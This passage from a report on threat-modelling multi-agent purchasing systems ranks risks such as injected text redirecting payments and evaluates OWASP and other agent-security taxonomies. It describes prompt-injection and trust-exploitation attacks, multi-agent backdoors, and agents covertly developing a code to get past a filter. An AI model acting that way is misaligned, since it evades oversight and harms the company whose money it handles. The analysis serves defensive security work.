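
| Threat | Before | Main controls | After | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injected text sends money to a stranger | 9 | Payee list in ordinary code; manager sees the supplier records | 3 | A false account gets onto the list |
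| 2. A new version of the skill changes invoices or leaks them | 6 | Pinned version; no internet access | 3 | The approved version has a fault nobody noticed |
| 3. A misread price leads to an order that is far too large | 4 | Comparison with earlier orders; separate memory for each purchase | 2 | Errors too small to stand out |
| 4. A thief orders goods with a stolen phone | 4 | Second login for orders; daily spending limit | 2 | Small orders before anyone reports the theft |
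| 5. Nobody can trace a bad payment to its cause | 4 | Protected logs that record the source of each account number | 2 | Causes outside the company's systems |
| 6. The search agent overpays an honest seller | 3 | Fixed rule for identical goods; outside price comparison | 2 | Offers that no fixed rule can compare |

The first threat ranks highest because the team rated both its likelihood and impact as high. The tree also helps explain why the payee list is the main control. *Case Studies* recommends firm limits like this one, enforced outside the model, for any agent that handles money.

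Different risks can have the same score. The fraud scores 3 after controls because it is unlikely but serious, while overpayment scores 3 before controls because it happens often but loses little money each time. The company might accept a small loss on many orders and still buy insurance against one large theft.

Several of the remaining risks now depend on the supplier records, which feed the payee list and the manager's screen. The team also checks invoices against them. This is sensible only if the records are harder to corrupt than the agents, so a person should confirm each new account by calling a number the company already has, and a second person should approve the change. The records are now one of the company's most valuable assets, although they didn't look important when the team first drew the system.

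Checking payees against a list also doesn't establish whether a permitted payment is justified. In Uchibeke's test, money still moved in 25,370 of the runs with the check, and he doesn't claim that those payments were legitimate. A real supplier could send the purchasing company a false invoice and be paid through an approved account. Matching each payment to an order and a delivery would catch many such cases, but not one where the delivered box contains the wrong goods.

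Someone with authority over the company's money should accept each remaining risk by name. The manager who approves payments is a poor choice because that manager's own mistakes are among those risks.

### Changes that should reopen the model

The ranked list describes the system on the day the team drew it. Aviv and colleagues have a useful rule for deciding when a payment system has become a different one. They define a new class of architecture when a design adds a trust boundary between roles, a shared store, a place where tools run, or a path by which an attack can reach different roles. The purchasing company can use the same conditions as reasons to reopen its model:

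- a sister company's agents start to place orders through the supervisor;
- the sales department's agents gain access to the shared memory;
- the document agent gains the ability to run scripts on another machine;
- the search agent can send messages directly to the payment agent.

Other changes alter the numbers but not the diagram. A new language model may comply with hostile text more or less often. A new version of the skill needs a fresh review before the company changes the pin. If the manager's requests double, the chance of a careless approval rises even though no software has changed. The team should also return to the model after an incident, including one at another company that uses similar agents.

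A team doesn't have to start again each time a new technique appears. Van hamme and colleagues point out that the team can see from its trees which objectives and harms the technique affects. With an attack graph, the team changes the relevant facts and runs the program again.

Software can prompt some of these reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a scanner that searches source code for agents' tools, memory and communication channels and assigns them to MAESTRO's layers. The company could run such a scanner whenever its developers change the code, and reopen the threat model if a new channel appears. A scan would not reveal that the manager has become busier, or that the finance department now accepts new bank details by email, so the people responsible for those procedures have to tell the team.

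## How complete and how useful the taxonomies are

The purchasing company's team attached OWASP codes to its threats. The codes don't show whether the team missed a threat, or whether another team would have chosen the same codes. A taxonomy can succeed or fail in three separate ways:

- Coverage: it includes the threats that exist.
- Consistency: two analysts put the same event in the same category.
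- Effect: teams that use it build safer systems.

A taxonomy can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. A list with the single entry "something goes wrong" would cover every threat, and all analysts would apply it the same way, but it wouldn't help anyone find a weakness.

### Coverage against a list of 193 threats

Nobody has a complete list of the threats to agents, so researchers have to measure a taxonomy's coverage against some other list. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories and scores 16 security frameworks on each. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy. A framework counts as covering a threat if it scores at least 2.

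OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first, covering 126 of the 193 threats (65.3 per cent) with at least indirect guidance. The paper cites the agentic Top 10 as its source for this framework, so that coverage came from ten entries. Only 28 threats (14.5 per cent) had a direct remedy. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services, tied for second at 62.2 per cent. MITRE ATLAS covered 52.8 per cent, and the lowest-ranked framework covered 6.2 per cent.

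The table shows which framework did best in each category. ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
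| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |

Across all 16 frameworks, non-determinism had the lowest average (1.231) and data leakage the next lowest (1.340). Non-determinism is a system's tendency to act differently on the same input. An attacker can exploit it with an instruction designed to work only some of the time, so that its effects look like the model's ordinary variation. If a seller's text changed one account number in fifty, the purchasing company might attribute the change to a misreading.

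Trust exploitation had the third-lowest average (1.369), which is more worrying because there is evidence that such attacks work. Nguyen and colleagues cite *The Dark Side of LLMs*, in which attacks through another agent had a success rate of 82.4 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for direct prompt injection.

### A contradiction in the results

The paper's abstract also claims that no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true if OWASP covers 65.3 per cent of the whole list, because a framework that covered at most half of each of the nine categories would cover at most half of the list.

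The category scores lead to the same conclusion. Every threat scores at least 1, a covered threat adds another point, and a direct remedy adds one more, so:

average score = 1 + share covered + share with a direct remedy

For OWASP overall, adding 1, the share covered (0.653) and the share with a direct remedy (0.145) gives 1.798, which matches the average in the paper. In identity and provenance, OWASP's average is 2.16, so the two shares add up to 1.16. The share with a direct remedy can't exceed the share covered, so OWASP must cover at least half of 1.16, or 58 per cent, of that category.

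The abstract probably misstates a different result. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged each category's scores over all 16 frameworks, and no category's average reached 1.6, the level at which they consider that most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. This result describes the frameworks as a group, so it is compatible with OWASP's 65.3 per cent.

### How far to rely on the 65.3 per cent

Nguyen and colleagues drafted their threats with a language model, which produced about 1,700 candidates from technical descriptions of agent systems. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes an initial review by one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI. Nguyen and colleagues call the listed threats plausible, not confirmed.

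The instructions to the model also put some frameworks at a disadvantage. The model had to explain how each threat differed from risks already known for single models, so that the list would not repeat what NIST's publications cover. The authors then scored NIST's AI Risk Management Framework against that list, so the framework's score of 48.7 per cent is weak evidence of how well it covers AI risks in general.

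The result also depends on how many entries the list divides each subject into. Injection has only seven entries, so it accounts for less than 4 per cent of a framework's result, although practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's LLM Top 10. Of the five threats that no framework covers, three concern particular planning algorithms, which the purchasing system may not use. A fourth is a catch-all entry for "other" trust exploitation risks.

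Finally, the authors did the scoring themselves, and their method section describes no second scorer. OWASP leads CDAO and ATFAA-SHIELD by six threats, and that lead would disappear if another scorer judged OWASP's guidance on those six to be minimal instead of indirect. The study is reasonable evidence that OWASP's list is among the broadest, but not that it is the best. The 65.3 per cent figure also does not estimate the share of attacks a team would anticipate by using the list, because the study counts every threat equally, however likely or harmful it is.

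### Gaps in OWASP's multi-agent guide

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), who study how agents interact, proposed 17 further classes of threat in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judged that OWASP's April 2025 guide did not cover ten of these and covered the other seven only in part.

They aim to identify possible threats before incidents occur. This lets them include attacks that nobody has yet recorded, but a threat's presence on their list is not evidence that it is common. The table compares five of their classes with version 1.1 of OWASP's taxonomy and with the agentic Top 10, both from December 2025.

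| Proposed threat | Example | Nearest later entry | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe escalation through delegation | An agent meant only to check work inherits permissions and starts to carry out tasks | T3, ASI03 | Close |
| Hallucinated inference | One agent invents a software function, and another accepts it | T5, ASI08 | Close |
| Multi-agent backdoors | Copies of a model share a hidden ability to signal to one another | T13 | Partial |
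| Covert coordination | A planning agent and a checking agent develop a code that gets past a filter | ASI10 | Partial |
| Reasoning collapse | A planning agent sets vague subgoals, and the executing agent tries actions that can't work | None of its own | Weak |

Escalation through delegation has the clearest match. In version 1.1, OWASP names role inheritance as a common route to privilege compromise (T3) and advises owners to stop agents from delegating privileges to one another unless a predefined workflow allows it. TechRepublic's summary of ASI03 also includes agents that unintentionally reuse or escalate inherited access.

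Covert coordination matches the OWASP list less closely. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a vendor's summary, describes ASI10's rogue agents as able to collude and copy themselves, but its definition starts with agents that are compromised or malicious. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt are concerned with agents that learn to coordinate without being compromised. The OpenAI agents that built their own message board in July 2026 are closer to this case, though many of them wrote openly about what they were doing.

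Reasoning collapse has no entry among the seventeen threats or the ten risks. T5 mentions destructive reasoning that affects an agent's use of tools, but the threat it describes starts with a false statement, and reasoning can collapse without one. For example, the supervisor might tell the document agent to "settle" an invoice. The document agent can't make payments, so it tries one unsuitable tool after another. Whether this belongs in a security taxonomy depends on whether the taxonomy covers failures without an adversary. OWASP includes some of these, such as an agent that deletes a database by mistake, so the lack of an adversary isn't enough reason to exclude reasoning collapse.

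These matches don't show that OWASP adopted the proposals. T3, T5 and T13 were already in its taxonomy in February 2025, six months before the paper, so some of the gaps were only in the multi-agent guide. Version 1.1 doesn't list either researcher as a contributor.

One of the remaining proposals covers the risk that a security filter, by cleaning or rewriting messages between agents, removes context the recipient needs. The purchasing system has this risk because its search agent is allowed to pass on only prices, quantities and item numbers. That rule stops hostile text, but it also drops a note that a price excludes delivery or that the goods won't arrive until March. The team should record this drawback in its threat model, and perhaps add fixed fields for delivery charges and dates.

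### Whether analysts agree

Researchers often measure consistency with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters when most items belong in one category. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, two coders agreed on 98.98 per cent of their answers to one question, but kappa was about 0. Nearly every attack had the same answer, so the coders would have agreed almost as often by chance.

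The same two coders agreed on the main class of each attack, a harder question, in 78.62 per cent of cases (kappa 0.75). That is good agreement, but it covers only the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. One coder found 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. Some of the mismatches arose because one coder split an attack into several records while the other kept it whole. The coders agreed on what a safeguard protects in only 40.91 per cent of cases.

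Other studies found similar or better agreement when people received a fixed set of cases. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), 20 volunteers with relevant backgrounds sorted 11 scenarios involving workplace agents and agreed with a kappa of 0.841. Its taxonomy gives each case two labels, one for where the risk enters and one for its effect. OWASP's categories mix these, which is why the Amazon Q incident could appear under both supply chain compromise and tool misuse. Separate labels may therefore improve consistency, but the study didn't compare the two designs. Its researchers also chose the scenarios to represent their categories, and real incidents are likely to fit less neatly.

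*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) used 303 real paid tasks from a marketplace where agents hire people. Two researchers decided which tasks raised a security concern (agreement kappa 0.86), then sorted those into six kinds of abuse (kappa 0.81).

People can also agree on how serious a threat is once someone has described it. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people to rate 25 of the threats they had listed for AP2, using the AIVSS scoring system. The raters answered questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92.3 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was lower, at 0.802, with a wide margin of error (0.520 to 0.978).

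Judging controls proved harder. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which follows MITRE ATLAS, two assessors rated the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60 per cent of the controls and were within one point of each other for 96.7 per cent. They often disagreed when a document described a control but no software visibly enforced it. This disagreement is a reason for caution about comparisons such as Nguyen and colleagues', where a difference of one point decides whether a framework covers a threat.

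None of these five studies asked people to sort the same events into OWASP's seventeen threats or ten agentic risks, so they can't show how consistently analysts use those lists. Agreement was highest when someone else had already chosen the cases. A company building a threat model has to find the threats itself, and the two lists in *Agents of Chaos* suggest that people differ much more at that stage. The purchasing company could test this with little effort by having two people list its threats separately and then compare their lists.

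### Whether a taxonomy makes a system safer

A taxonomy improves safety only if it helps a team find threats they would otherwise miss, the team chooses controls that address those threats, and the controls work.

There is some evidence on how well threat-modelling methods find threats, though it does not concern OWASP's lists. Aviv and colleagues compared their MAESTRO catalogue of 48 AP2 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. One run on each of five system designs produced 124 threat descriptions. These fully matched 19 of the 48 threats and partly matched 13, or two-thirds in total. The tool found no threats that were missing from the catalogue.

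Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 threats the tool had missed and, after resolving one disagreement, accepted all of them as valid and distinct. The tool missed four of the seven threats to accountability, such as lost or misleading evidence, but only one of the nine that concern authority. This fits the concern that reviewing components one by one misses what happens between roles. But the study compared a research team's catalogue with single automated runs, so it doesn't show whether MAESTRO or the researchers' own effort accounts for the difference.

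A catalogue can also become a set of tests. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that selects the threats relevant to a particular AP2 system. It then inspects the code, compares how different roles interpret the same transaction, and runs simulated attacks. Each of the three techniques consistently found at least one threat that the other two missed. Aviv and colleagues tested the scanner only on systems they had built, so its performance on other companies' code is unknown.

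There is better evidence that particular controls work. For example, Uchibeke's check outside the model stopped every payment to a forbidden recipient in his test. But that doesn't show that teams who read a taxonomy are more likely to install such a check or install it correctly.

None of these studies compares a system designed with a taxonomy against one designed without. In a feasible trial, several teams could harden copies of the same application, some with OWASP's list and some without, and outside testers could attack all of them. The testers should not know which teams had the list, and their attacks should include some that the list doesn't mention. OWASP (2025) already offers a practice application, FinBot, that people can attack in a controlled environment.

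Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest tests for measuring whether interactions between agents have become safer. One is chaos engineering, in which testers delay or corrupt messages to see whether the rest of the system recovers. Another, NetSafe, makes some agents spread false or harmful content and measures how far it travels through different arrangements of agents. A team could run either test before and after using a taxonomy, though any improvement might come from the extra attention rather than the taxonomy.

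### A short common list or an analysis of each system

OWASP argues for a simple reference partly because of who will use it. In version 1.1, it says formal methods can "impose cognitive barriers" that deter newcomers from understanding threats in a new field. It also wants people to discuss agent systems in consistent language. Sotiropoulos and colleagues add that the agentic Top 10 reflects the experience of the first organisations to adopt agents. On this view, a developer achieves more by reading ten entries and removing one dangerous permission than by starting a thorough analysis and never finishing it.

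Aviv and colleagues start from the objection that the threats depend on how a particular system is built. In one of their attacks, a payment platform keeps the payment tokens of several merchants' customers in one data store. The store's records don't include the merchant, so one merchant can obtain a token that belongs to a rival's customer. A reviewer might classify this as identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), but that label wouldn't lead anyone to check how the store indexes its records. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have to follow a token through the design.

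Nguyen and colleagues offer another alternative, a much longer list that keeps individual threats separate because they considered broad categories imprecise. One threat on their list is that requests are approved automatically when nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a request on a Friday and have it approved before the reviewer returned on Monday. The purchasing company might read OWASP's entry on overwhelming human reviewers (T10) without asking what happens to a payment request while its manager is away. The more specific entry describes that problem directly, and the company can respond by making unanswered requests expire.

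Reviewing the extra detail takes time. At five minutes per entry, a team could go through the agentic Top 10 in 50 minutes, the 193 threats in about 16 hours, and all 1,700 original candidates in about 142 hours. Many entries in the longer list would not apply, and a tired reviewer might assess the rest carelessly.

OWASP recommends using its lists alongside a threat-modelling method, so the two sides differ mainly over what to do when time is short. The answer depends on whether most teams go on to diagram their own system after finishing the list. If they do, a short list takes little time and gives them a common vocabulary, but if most stop there, it could leave them falsely confident about threats like the merchants' shared store.

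The harm a system could cause is a better guide to how much analysis it needs. An assistant that only searches public documents may need no more than the short list and a few fixed limits. The purchasing system moves money and takes text from strangers, so its team should draw the flows first, then use the ten entries to look for omissions.
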